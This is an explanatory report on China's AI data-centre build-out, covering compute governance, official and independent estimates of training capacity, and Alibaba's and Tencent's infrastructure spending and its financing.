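# AI data centres in China: investment, renewable power and government control of computing capacity

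## What AI computing capacity is and who decides about it in China

Computing capacity is the amount of calculation that installed chips can do per second. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need it for training, the long calculation that produces a model, and for inference, running the finished model for users. They install most of the chips in data centres, industrial buildings with large supplies of electricity and cooling. China is building many of these centres with money from cloud companies, state telecom operators and governments, and its planners want much of the new capacity near wind and solar plants. In April 2026 the national leadership made the computing network one of six basic infrastructure networks, alongside those for water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as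 key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

Compute governance means using chips, data centres and access to them to oversee or steer AI development. American officials do this by restricting chip exports, and Chinese officials do it by deciding where data centres may be built and who may fund them. How much either side can achieve depends partly on how much of China's computing capacity can be used together on one large model.

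### Inside an AI data centre

Most AI computation runs on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series that carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel. Chinese sources often call them "cards". Each accelerator needs fast memory close by, because it cannot calculate while it waits for data, and fast links to neighbouring chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists memory capacity, memory bandwidth and chip-to-chip bandwidth alongside raw speed as measures of a chip's quality.

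Servers contain both accelerators and ordinary processors. Data centres also have storage systems, network switches, cooling equipment, batteries and backup generators. Servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, storage about 5% and network equipment up to 5%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Cooling uses about 7% in the efficient centres of the largest cloud companies and over 30% in poorly run corporate ones.

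Training places heavier demands on this equipment than inference does. A developer splits one calculation across thousands of accelerators, which must keep exchanging intermediate results, so a slow connection delays all of them. Developers therefore usually put the chips in one place. Ten thousand accelerators in a single well-connected cluster can train a model that the same number spread over fifty towns could train only very slowly or not at all. Inference is easier to spread out, because a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips and an operator can run copies in many buildings. Inference still takes most of the capacity because so many people use the models. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its AI workload, though that figure dates from 2021.

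Distance from the user matters far less for training. In People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), Zhang Xianghong, who heads a Chinese working group on data infrastructure standards, compared remote surgery to an ambulance in the emergency lane and model training to a delivery truck that can wait. A training run in a remote province can tolerate much longer delays than those China Mobile's Hubei branch offers, which are 1 millisecond within a city and 10 milliseconds from Wuhan to the national hubs, according to the same article.

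Training is difficult to run on an unsteady power supply because a power cut stops every chip in the run, and the developer has to resume from the last saved state. In *算电协同的路径重构与产业机遇*, an analysis of computing and electricity for the rating agency Dagong, Li and Wang identify the mismatch between continuous computing load and intermittent wind and solar output as a main obstacle to pairing the two. For training, the interior provinces' distance from users is therefore less of a problem than their intermittent renewable power. Inference poses a different difficulty because its load jumps with user demand.

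### Units

For example, Sastry and colleagues describe an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, each of which can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

| Unit | Meaning | Example: 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| EFLOPS | A billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second | About 20 EFLOPS for the cluster |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers; American export rules apply it to chips | 990 × 16, or about 15,800 per chip |
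| Megawatt (MW) | A million watts of electrical power | Over 25 MW, before separate networking, storage and cooling |
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total electricity divided by the electricity that the computing equipment uses | At a PUE of 1.25, 25 MW of equipment means about 31 MW for the site |
| Utilisation | The share of capacity doing useful work | At 30%, 20 EFLOPS yield about 6 |

China's official statistics use EFLOPS. Xinhua put the country's "intelligent computing capacity", the statistical category for capacity suited to AI, at 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026. Local documents often use PFLOPS, shortened to "P", which is a thousandth of an EFLOPS. Neither unit specifies the length of the numbers being processed, and chips work faster on shorter numbers. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, explains that 16-bit arithmetic is quicker and less exact than 32-bit, and gives China's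 national target for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS at 32 bits, which is not directly comparable with a 16-bit figure. TPP reduces this problem by accounting for bit length, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

EFLOPS is a rate, whereas a training run requires a total. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and assume that chips achieve 30% of their theoretical speed. On those figures the 20,000-chip cluster would need about 39 days:

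20,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds × 39 days ≈ 2 × 10^25

If the same chips were split among ten sites with no usable link between them, each site would need more than a year, but the national EFLOPS total would be the same.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a lower figure means less goes to cooling and other overhead. China's average fell from 1.54 to 1.48 over the last year of a three-year action plan, and officials then set a goal of 1.25 for large centres by 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. A centre can have a low PUE even if its servers draw power while doing little work.

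Utilisation is the easiest of these terms to misread because it can refer to three different measures. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) tracks the share of racks that hold equipment. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) asks for stronger justification of new projects in areas where that share is below 50%. But a full rack may still contain idle chips. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing provider DataCanvas, told Wang and Yang in an interview for *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺* (2026) that most customers who do not build foundation models rarely use more than 20% of their accelerators' capacity. He compared them to people who rent a car for a month and drive it for two or three days. Fang sells computing by the amount consumed, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the waste, but his distinction between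 occupied and working hardware is sound. The 30% in the GPT-4 calculation is a third measure, the fraction of theoretical speed that a chip reaches while it is busy.

### The case for governing AI through chips

Writers had discussed computing capacity as a policy tool before 2024, when Sastry and colleagues first set out the argument in full. They begin by noting that developers have built more capable models by using more computation. The computation used for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 onwards. Anyone who can see or limit large concentrations of accelerators therefore has some influence over who builds the most capable systems.

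They argue that this control is practical because computing hardware, unlike data, algorithms and finished models, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A large cluster fills a building the size of several football fields and draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. A chip's owner can disconnect a user, and two users cannot use the same operations at the same moment, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.

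The remaining property is the concentration of supply. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. This concentration gives the American government and its allies their influence over China's capacity. Beijing has authority over the land, grid connections and bank loans that data centres need and, for much of the industry, over their owners.

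Sastry and colleagues attach substantial caveats. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whether it trains models, hosts shopping websites or stands half empty, so an authority also needs reports from the operator. Owners might hide a centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, although the most advanced models keep needing more. Controls on hardware can therefore affect who leads in AI for longer than they can prevent others from building models with a given ability. Some dangerous specialised models may need little computation even without better algorithms.

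Two of their caveats apply especially to China. Export restrictions strengthen the incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, so restrictions that rely on concentrated supply may eventually make it less concentrated. And if developers learn to split training efficiently across many smaller, less conspicuous centres, China's scattered capacity would become more useful for training and harder for outsiders to assess. The national computing network that planners are building sends data and tasks to a centre with free capacity. This is much easier than making distant chips act as one machine, so the network does not by itself make efficient training across sites possible.

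Sastry and colleagues themselves also raise a political objection, that a state that can oversee computation for safety can use the same powers for surveillance or to entrench itself. They leave open which measures are desirable, and the co-authors disagree about this.

### Who decides in China

The Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, set national policy on computing capacity. According to a translation published by WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce, the 15th five-year plan, for 2026–2030, commits the government to common technical standards, more public cloud services and a platform for monitoring and scheduling computing capacity. Ministries and local governments have to turn these commitments into projects.

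The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, has the broadest role. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it issued the 2021 plan for regional computing hubs jointly with the internet regulator, MIIT and the National Energy Administration. It also reviews whether projects make economic sense. The National Data Administration, which began work in October 2023, coordinates data infrastructure across regions and is developing the national monitoring and scheduling platform.

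MIIT regulates the telecom and electronics industries, and so deals with equipment, technical standards and networks. In May 2026 it added computing facilities to its list for energy inspections, alongside steel and cement, according to Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure* (2026). The National Energy Administration plans the electricity supply. In its June 2026 plan, the first national energy plan to mention computing capacity, it forecasts that electricity demand from computing will grow by more than 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China’s new-energy plan*. The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls and trade disputes, which gives it a say over technology that crosses the border.

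Provinces and cities choose projects and offer money. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) sets a target of 100,000 PFLOPS (100 EFLOPS) of schedulable AI capacity by 2027. The plan includes a cluster of at least 10,000 accelerators under a partnership with Xinjiang, far to the north-west, and assigns the work to named city bureaus. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that Jiujiang, a much smaller city on the Yangtze, offers computing subsidies, rewards for electricity use and a 2 billion yuan industry fund.

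Three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, own both long-distance networks and data centres. China Mobile is developing sites that will draw a gigawatt, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Private cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent buy accelerators for their own models and rent capacity to others. They sometimes choose regions with cheap power, such as Inner Mongolia, where Xinhua counted 20 of the 30 leading private computing companies by mid-2026, with combined investment above 200 billion yuan.

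The government launched the hub programme, known as East Data, West Computing, on 17 February 2022. MIIT and five other bodies issued their action plan in October 2023, and the NDRC and the National Data Administration followed with guidance on the national network in December. Large cloud companies raised their spending in 2025. The current five-year plan appeared in March 2026.

### Where their interests differ

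The sharpest conflict is between the central planners and local governments. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), describes local officials who raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without considering the grid, renewable supply or actual demand. A new centre brings a city investment and helps it look good to its superiors, while others bear most of the cost of spare capacity. The NDRC has responded by tightening reviews and banning small computing projects funded by local authorities, according to Tom's Hardware. *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes the same shift across industrial policy towards more central direction and more discipline for firms and local governments.

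Still, the central government depends on local governments. Cheng (2025) finds that local governments steer AI firms towards national objectives mainly by paying them, and rarely coerce them. The same subsidies can therefore advance Beijing's policy in one city and lead to surplus buildings in another. Trivium China's *How China’s AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency* describes a case in which the two levels worked together. The central authorities banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, while local governments increasingly subsidised the centres' electricity bills.

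Ministries' work also overlaps. The National Data Administration is building its monitoring and scheduling platform, while MIIT is working with the three telecom operators on a cloud platform to sell unused capacity, BTW Media reports. NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, which both bodies co-signed, do not specify which ministries will carry them out. Zhang Huawei, a product manager at China Mobile, told People's Daily that it was an open question whether the network needs a single scheduling authority and how participants should share the proceeds.

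The state both supports private cloud companies and competes with them. Schaefer reads the plan's support for public cloud services as an effort to move organisations from their own small server rooms to large platforms such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, which use scarce chips more efficiently. That would bring those companies customers, but a state-run marketplace for spare capacity could take some of them away. The marketplace would work best if private owners let a public body see how busy their chips are, though they have commercial reasons to keep that information private.

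## Estimating how much computing capacity China has for training

Two government bodies, MIIT and the National Data Administration (NDA), publish totals for intelligent computing capacity. Any estimate of China's training capacity has to start from those totals because the owners of the chips disclose so little. The two totals were close in the summer of 2025. An MIIT vice-minister gave 788 EFLOPS for the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), and the head of the NDA gave 780 EFLOPS in late August, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025).

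A year later the two figures were about 10% apart. MIIT reported 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026 (CCTV News, *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power*, 2026). Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2,400 EFLOPS for the same date, up 50.9% since the end of 2025 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). That rise is consistent with the NDA's December figure of 1,590 EFLOPS (CCPIT, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026), so Hu was evidently continuing the NDA's series.

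| Date | Announced by | Capacity (EFLOPS) | Large sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | |
| August 2025 | NDA | 780 | |
| End of 2025 | NDA | 1,590 | 42 ten-thousand-card clusters |
| End of June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | 52 facilities with over 10,000 accelerators each |
| End of June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | |
| Target for 2030 | MIIT | 9,800 | |

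On 1 July, Song (2026) reported another figure, 1,882 EFLOPS, in *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reached 1.882 Million PFlops*, but did not give a measurement date. The figure would fit a count from the spring.

Xinhua labelled both MIIT's 2,185 and the NDA's 1,590 as FP16, or 16-bit arithmetic, so the two series use the same number format. The counts of large sites are less comparable because the NDA counted clusters, whereas MIIT counted facilities, which can hold 10,000 accelerators in several separate clusters. Some of the apparent increase from 42 to 52 may therefore come from MIIT's looser definition.

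### Growth so far and the target for 2030

Capacity grew 37% in the first half of 2026 if measured from the NDA's figure of 1,590 to MIIT's 2,185, and 51% in Hu's series. Compounded over a full year, those rates would be 89% and 128%. MIIT's own comparison with June 2025 shows growth of 177%, which is higher because the total doubled in the second half of 2025.

MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communication sector sets the target of 9,800 EFLOPS, according to the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*. If the target uses the same 16-bit format, and if "by 2030" means the end of that year, the required growth from June 2026 is about 40% a year:

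(9,800 ÷ 2,185)^(1 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 1.40

This percentage growth rate is less than half the recent one, mostly because the base is now so much larger. It does not mean that MIIT expects construction to slow down. The remaining 7,615 EFLOPS, spread evenly over nine half-years, come to about 850 per half-year, while China added between 595 and 810 in the first half of 2026, depending on the series.

Global capacity has been growing much faster than 40% a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that global AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. China's official total grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026, so on these figures China roughly kept pace. At 40% a year it would fall behind unless global growth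 slowed sharply. But the target may well be a minimum. At the 89% rate, China would pass 9,800 EFLOPS around the end of 2028.

### Converting EFLOPS into chips

The usual unit for comparing countries is the H100 equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would have the same theoretical speed. At 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each H100, MIIT's total converts as follows:

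2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 million H100 equivalents

Hu's 2,400 EFLOPS come to 2.4 million, and the NDA's 1,590 for the end of 2025 to 1.6 million.

The FP16 label rules out 8-bit and 32-bit readings of the 2,185 EFLOPS figure, which would give very different chip counts. An H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the 8-bit reading would amount to only 1.1 million chips. An H100 does about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the 32-bit reading would give 33 million chips, well above Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million for the whole world.

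The total is still uncertain because neither MIIT nor the NDA specified which chip speed it counts. Chipmakers often advertise double the "dense" speed, but a chip reaches the doubled speed only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros. The figure of 989 trillion is the dense speed. If some operators reported the doubled speed, the true total is between 1.1 and 2.2 million.

Epoch AI bases its own H100 equivalents on dense 8-bit operations. Most of the chips in question, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so their speed relative to the H100 is the same at either precision. The official totals can therefore be compared with Epoch AI's with little difficulty.

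### Estimates from chip sales, imports and production

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in spring 2026. Zakaria tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use. Legal imports came to about 460,000 H100 equivalents, mostly reduced-performance versions that American chipmakers designed for the Chinese market. Smuggled chips added 452,000 and Chinese-made chips 904,000, over three quarters of them from Huawei. Chinese companies also rent just over a million in data centres abroad, which brings the total to 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

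The estimates of these components differ greatly in quality. Zakaria took legal imports largely from company filings, but estimated smuggling with a simulation that used assumed probabilities. News of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised the simulation's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The figure for rented capacity is weaker still, and it is not comparable with the official totals, which describe facilities in China. Without it, Zakaria's count is about 1.8 million, fairly close to the 1.6 million implied by the NDA's figure for the end of 2025.

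Epoch AI's estimates of China's AI computing capacity differ in what they cover. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, or about a million H100 equivalents. That figure excludes smuggled chips and those made by Chinese companies other than Huawei. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs and production data to estimate that about 10% of chips since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States (*Geopolitics of AI*).

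The table applies Epoch AI's percentages to a world stock of 20 million, so those entries are approximate.

| Estimate | What it counts | China (million H100 equivalents) | United States, same basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA, end of 2025 | Intelligent computing capacity in China | 1.6 | |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that companies own, without smuggling | 1.0 | 14 for the five largest cloud companies |
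| Epoch AI, since 2022 | Chips by country of destination | 2.0 | 14 |
| Epoch AI, through 2025 | Smuggled chips only | 0.66 (0.29–1.6) | |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Chips in China, with smuggling | 1.8 (1.1–3.0) | |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | The same plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 (1.8–4.8) | |

The range of 1.1 to 3.0 million comes from adding the low ends of Zakaria's three components together and doing the same with the high ends, so it is wider than a true 90% range.

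Most central estimates of the number of chips inside China around the end of 2025 fall between 1.6 and 2 million, and the United States had about seven times as many. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zakaria took many of the sales figures from Epoch AI. Nick Corvino's companion article for ChinaTalk started instead from the amount of computing that Chinese models require, and also reached 2.8 million including capacity abroad. But Corvino acknowledges that this involved a good deal of guesswork and that both articles could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The NDA's total is probably a better check on the chip counts, since officials appear to compile it from data centres rather than sales.

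Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about the combined capacity of all the chips in China.

The chip counts also cast doubt on the official growth rate. Between June and December 2025 the official total rose by about 800 EFLOPS, or 810,000 H100 equivalents. That is nearly as much as Zakaria's figure for all the chips Chinese chipmakers had ever delivered, and legal sales of Nvidia's H20, the main imported chip, had stopped in April. Over the same six months the number of standard racks rose by only 27%. Operators may have been installing chips bought earlier. But part of the doubling probably came from officials counting sites they had previously missed, in which case the 177% growth rate overstates how fast China was building.

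### Why the total overstates training capacity

An EFLOPS total adds up the theoretical speeds of all chips, whatever their age or purpose. For example, China bought about 1.5 million H20s. Their ample memory bandwidth makes them very good at inference, but each has only about 15% of an H100's speed. Matching 10,000 H100s in training would require about 67,000 H20s and a network able to connect them. The total may also include the A100s that Chinese companies bought between 2020 and 2022. Zakaria did not subtract chips that had burned out.

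Many sites are also too small to train the largest models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, sets out what centres of different sizes can do in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). Training a general model with over 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end accelerators. Centres of around 100 PFLOPS, or about 100 H100 equivalents, are enough for inference or for adapting an existing model to an industry. Wuhan's municipal AI centre has 400 PFLOPS, or about 400 H100 equivalents, and has attracted more than 400 companies. That may be a good use of the centre, but it doesn't add to China's ability to train the largest models. According to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026), the province's 284 data centres together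 held 65.5 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity at the end of 2025, an average of about 230 H100 equivalents each.

MIIT's 52 large facilities give a rough minimum for what is left. Each has at least 10,000 accelerators, for a total of at least 520,000. These would make up 24% of the national total if they were all H100s, or 8% if they were all Huawei's older Ascend 910B, which Zakaria rates at about a third of an H100. The real share must be higher because some facilities have far more than 10,000 accelerators, but MIIT did not publish their sizes.

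Even chips in the same building may not work well together. Nvidia's NVLink connection is over ten times faster than the standard link used with Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI. Huawei has since built its own connection for systems of 384 chips, with less than half of NVLink's bandwidth and weaker software support. Mixing brands is even harder. *智能算力服务研究报告* (CAICT, 2026) describes large costs for rewriting code when a company moves a model from one maker's chips to another's. Nvidia also will not service smuggled chips.

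Chinese telecom operators have tried to overcome the limits of single sites by training models across several. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model over 300 kilometres with more than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster. China Mobile and its partners kept over 98% with a 70-billion-parameter model. So far these are demonstrations by companies that sell network capacity, and a model of that size is small compared with those that need 100,000 accelerators.

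Inference takes a large share of the remaining capacity, though nobody seems to know how large. CAICT cites a forecast by the market researcher IDC that training would account for 27.4% of China's intelligent computing capacity in 2025 and inference for 72.6%. But in the same study, CAICT estimates that training makes up over 70% of current demand and expects inference to reach that level only later. IDC's forecast fits the growth in usage better. Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024. On IDC's split, about 600,000 of the 2.2 million H100 equivalents would be available for training, spread over many sites and owners. OpenAI divided its 1.7 million about evenly between inference and research, including training, so it alone may have had more capacity for developing models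 than all of China had for training.

The government also could not simply assign the rest to one developer, because the NDA's national platform could schedule only 110 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, about 7% of the total.

### How long a training run takes

The formula behind the GPT-4 calculation works for any run:

time = operations required ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × efficiency)

Efficiency is again the share of theoretical speed that busy chips reach. Chinese clusters that achieve 40–50% count as good, according to CAICT, so 40% is a slightly generous assumption for an average one. For the size of the run, a suitable example is Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 operations and lists it as the largest known run, although newer models have probably used more. On 10,000 H100s the calculation is:

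5 × 10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 126 million seconds, or four years

No developer would wait that long, since the model would be obsolete years before training finished. The same run would take just under five months on 100,000 H100s, and less than a week if all 2,185 EFLOPS in China could act as one machine. China has more than enough total capacity for a run of this size, but the difficulty is getting enough of it into one place.

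The label "ten-thousand-card cluster" is a poor guide to how long a training run would take. China Mobile's centre in Harbin, which CAICT calls the largest single cluster of any telecom operator in the world, has 6.93 EFLOPS, or about 7,000 H100 equivalents. It would need about twelve weeks for a run the size of GPT-4's, at 2 × 10^25 operations, and nearly six years for one the size of Grok 4's. Dozens of Chinese sites may therefore be able to train a model on the scale of the best of 2023, but very few could train one on the scale of the best of 2025. A government that wanted to oversee only the largest runs would need to monitor only a few sites.

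Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia would be on that list. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence to estimate the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100 equivalents in November 2026. At 40% efficiency, the site could complete the Grok 4 run in six months if Huawei can make all its Ascend chips there work on one task. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, which would cut the time to three and a half months.

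Larger Chinese clusters are on the way, but their speed will depend heavily on which chips they use. At a Shanghai trade fair in July 2026, the server maker Sugon showed the Dawning 8000, the first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 cards, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). By Zakaria's conversions, 100,000 Ascend 910Cs would equal 77,000 H100s, while 100,000 chips from Hygon, another Chinese maker, would equal only 17,000. The Grok 4 run would take about six months on the Ascend chips and well over two years on the Hygon chips.

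Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger would have been the largest in the world in August 2024, when the record was 80,000 H100 equivalents. The record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

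## Paying for the build-out: cloud companies, telecom operators and the state

A Chinese company building a site as large as Colossus 2 would need a great deal of money and more advanced chips than it can easily get. A few private internet companies account for most of the spending that outsiders can trace. The state's largest plan for AI data centres still seems to be a draft. American companies are spending roughly six to ten times as much as Chinese ones in 2026, depending on the estimate used for China.

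### Alibaba's 380 billion yuan plan

In February 2025 Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, told investors that it would put more than 380 billion yuan (about $56 billion) into cloud and AI infrastructure over the next three years, exceeding its spending over the past decade, according to the financial site MarketBeat (2025). By November 2025 Alibaba's managers thought that this might be "on the low side", MarketBeat reported. They also said that the return on the money was hard to quantify.

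The plan covers capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Alibaba's free cash flow, roughly the cash its business brings in minus capital expenditure, turned negative in the plan's first full financial year.

| Period | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Free cash flow (billion yuan) | Cash and liquid investments at the end (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
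| April 2024–March 2025 | | +73.9 | |
| April 2025–March 2026 | about 123 | −46.6 | 520.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 67.7 | −44.7 | 474.5 |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | −34.5 | 487.9 |

The 123 billion yuan figure is inferred from Alibaba's annual results. Operations brought in 76.2 billion yuan and free cash flow was minus 46.6 billion, so the company must have spent about the difference between the two. These totals cover the whole group, but most of the money goes on computing. Alibaba put its spending on AI and cloud infrastructure alone at about 120 billion yuan in the four quarters to September 2025.

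The table also helps clarify a Reuters story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026). The story says Alibaba spent half of the 380 billion "this year" under a plan for 2026–29. That would be 190 billion, but Alibaba spent at most about 120 billion in the first six months of 2026. Its spending from April 2025 to June 2026 was almost exactly 190 billion, so the halfway mark almost certainly refers to those five quarters.

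By the end of September 2026, six quarters into its twelve-quarter plan, Alibaba had spent about 241 billion yuan, or 63% of the planned amount. At the average pace of the last two quarters, it would spend the rest by spring 2027, nearly a year early.

Some of the recent increase in capital spending adds little to training capacity. Alibaba's capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026 was 75% higher than a year earlier. Its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) attributes this partly to the timing of purchases, partly to higher prices for many chip components, and partly to buying ordinary processors for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The company gave the same reasons for a 60% rise in the third quarter and added that it was expanding capacity faster, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

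### Where Alibaba finds the money

Alibaba's operations brought in 15.7 billion yuan of cash in the third quarter, less than a third of what it spent on infrastructure. That figure was helped by customers paying for cloud services in advance, according to Yicai's *阿里最新财报* (2026). Net profit was much higher, at 64.4 billion yuan, but it depended on 73.3 billion yuan of interest and investment income. Most of that income came from changes in the market value of Alibaba's shareholdings, and Alibaba can't spend those gains on servers until it sells the shares.

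Alibaba has therefore turned to its reserves and its shareholders. In August 2026 it sold HK$80 billion of new shares, worth about 69 billion yuan, and said that all the proceeds would go into AI, mainly infrastructure, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). The sale raised less than the 79 billion yuan that flowed out over the second and third quarters, but it explains why Alibaba's reserves still grew in the third quarter. The average number of shares was about 3.1% higher than a year earlier, as calculated in *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (凤凰网财经, 2026), so each existing share now represents a slightly smaller part of the company.

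At the third quarter's rate of outflow, Alibaba's 488 billion yuan of liquid funds would last about three and a half years, before counting its debts. But chief executive Eddie Wu expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to stay negative until the second half of 2028. The company has also filed confidentially to list its chip subsidiary, T-Head, on a stock exchange, which could bring in more outside money.

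### The claim of payback within three years

In August 2026, nine months after Alibaba's managers called the return on AI spending hard to quantify, Wu told investors that the company expected to break even on that spending within three years. He based this on current average gross margins, according to BNN Bloomberg. Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of providing a service, so it excludes research and marketing costs.

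A rough check is possible with the third-quarter results. To recover 241 billion yuan in three years, Alibaba needs about 80 billion a year. Its cloud division, which includes T-Head, earned 8.8 billion in the quarter, or 35 billion a year, after depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment losing its value. Depreciation uses no cash, so it has to be added back. If Alibaba writes the equipment off over five years, which is an assumption, that adds 48 billion a year:

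241 ÷ (35 + 48) ≈ 2.9 years

The claim therefore looks possible for the cloud division, though this calculation is generous because it credits the new equipment with profits from older servers and from software. The result is much worse with Alibaba's AI laboratories and applications included. They lost 10.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, more than the cloud division earned, partly because of the cost of running the Qwen app for its users. They are also customers of the cloud division, so some of its revenue comes from elsewhere in Alibaba. Counting their losses, the payback time doubles:

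241 ÷ (35 + 48 − 42) ≈ 5.9 years

Some of the laboratories' costs grow with every additional user, although their losses also include research that may pay off later. Wang and Yang report that Martin Lau, the president of Alibaba's rival Tencent, has warned that the economics of the internet don't carry over to AI because each answer is costly to deliver. Wu's response is to replace chips that Alibaba buys with its own, which he expects to raise margins substantially. He also says that customers still want more capacity than Alibaba can offer, a shortage that should support prices while it lasts.

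### A 20-gigawatt target that may shrink

In September 2026 Wu set a longer-term goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. On 16 November the American government published a rule restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Three days later Wu said that Alibaba might have to lower both the capacity goal and its capital expenditure plan, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期* (2026).

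The cluster of 20,000 H100s described earlier needs about 31 megawatts, including cooling and other overhead. At that ratio, 20 gigawatts would supply about 13 million H100s, nearly six times the official total for all of China in June 2026. Half the target would still supply nearly three times that total. The comparison is loose, since Alibaba's sites also hold ordinary servers and newer chips do more work per watt.

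Wu expects cloud revenue to grow by 30–45% in 2027, compared with 53% in the third quarter of 2026, and by 50% or more again in 2028. He kept the goal of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. According to 凤凰网财经, the brokerage Mizuho described the rule's effect as a delay and raised its price target for Alibaba's shares. That judgement depends heavily on T-Head, whose next chips are due to enter mass production in 2027 and 2028. Alibaba expects them to provide most of its new AI capacity after 2027. If production slips, Alibaba may have the money to expand before it has the chips.

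### Tencent and ByteDance

Tencent's capital expenditure was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, only 3% more than the year before and less than it had planned. Its president, Martin Lau, said the company had wanted to buy accelerators but for a long time could not get them. Capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026 rose 16% from a year earlier to 31.9 billion yuan. At that pace, it would reach about 128 billion yuan for the full year.

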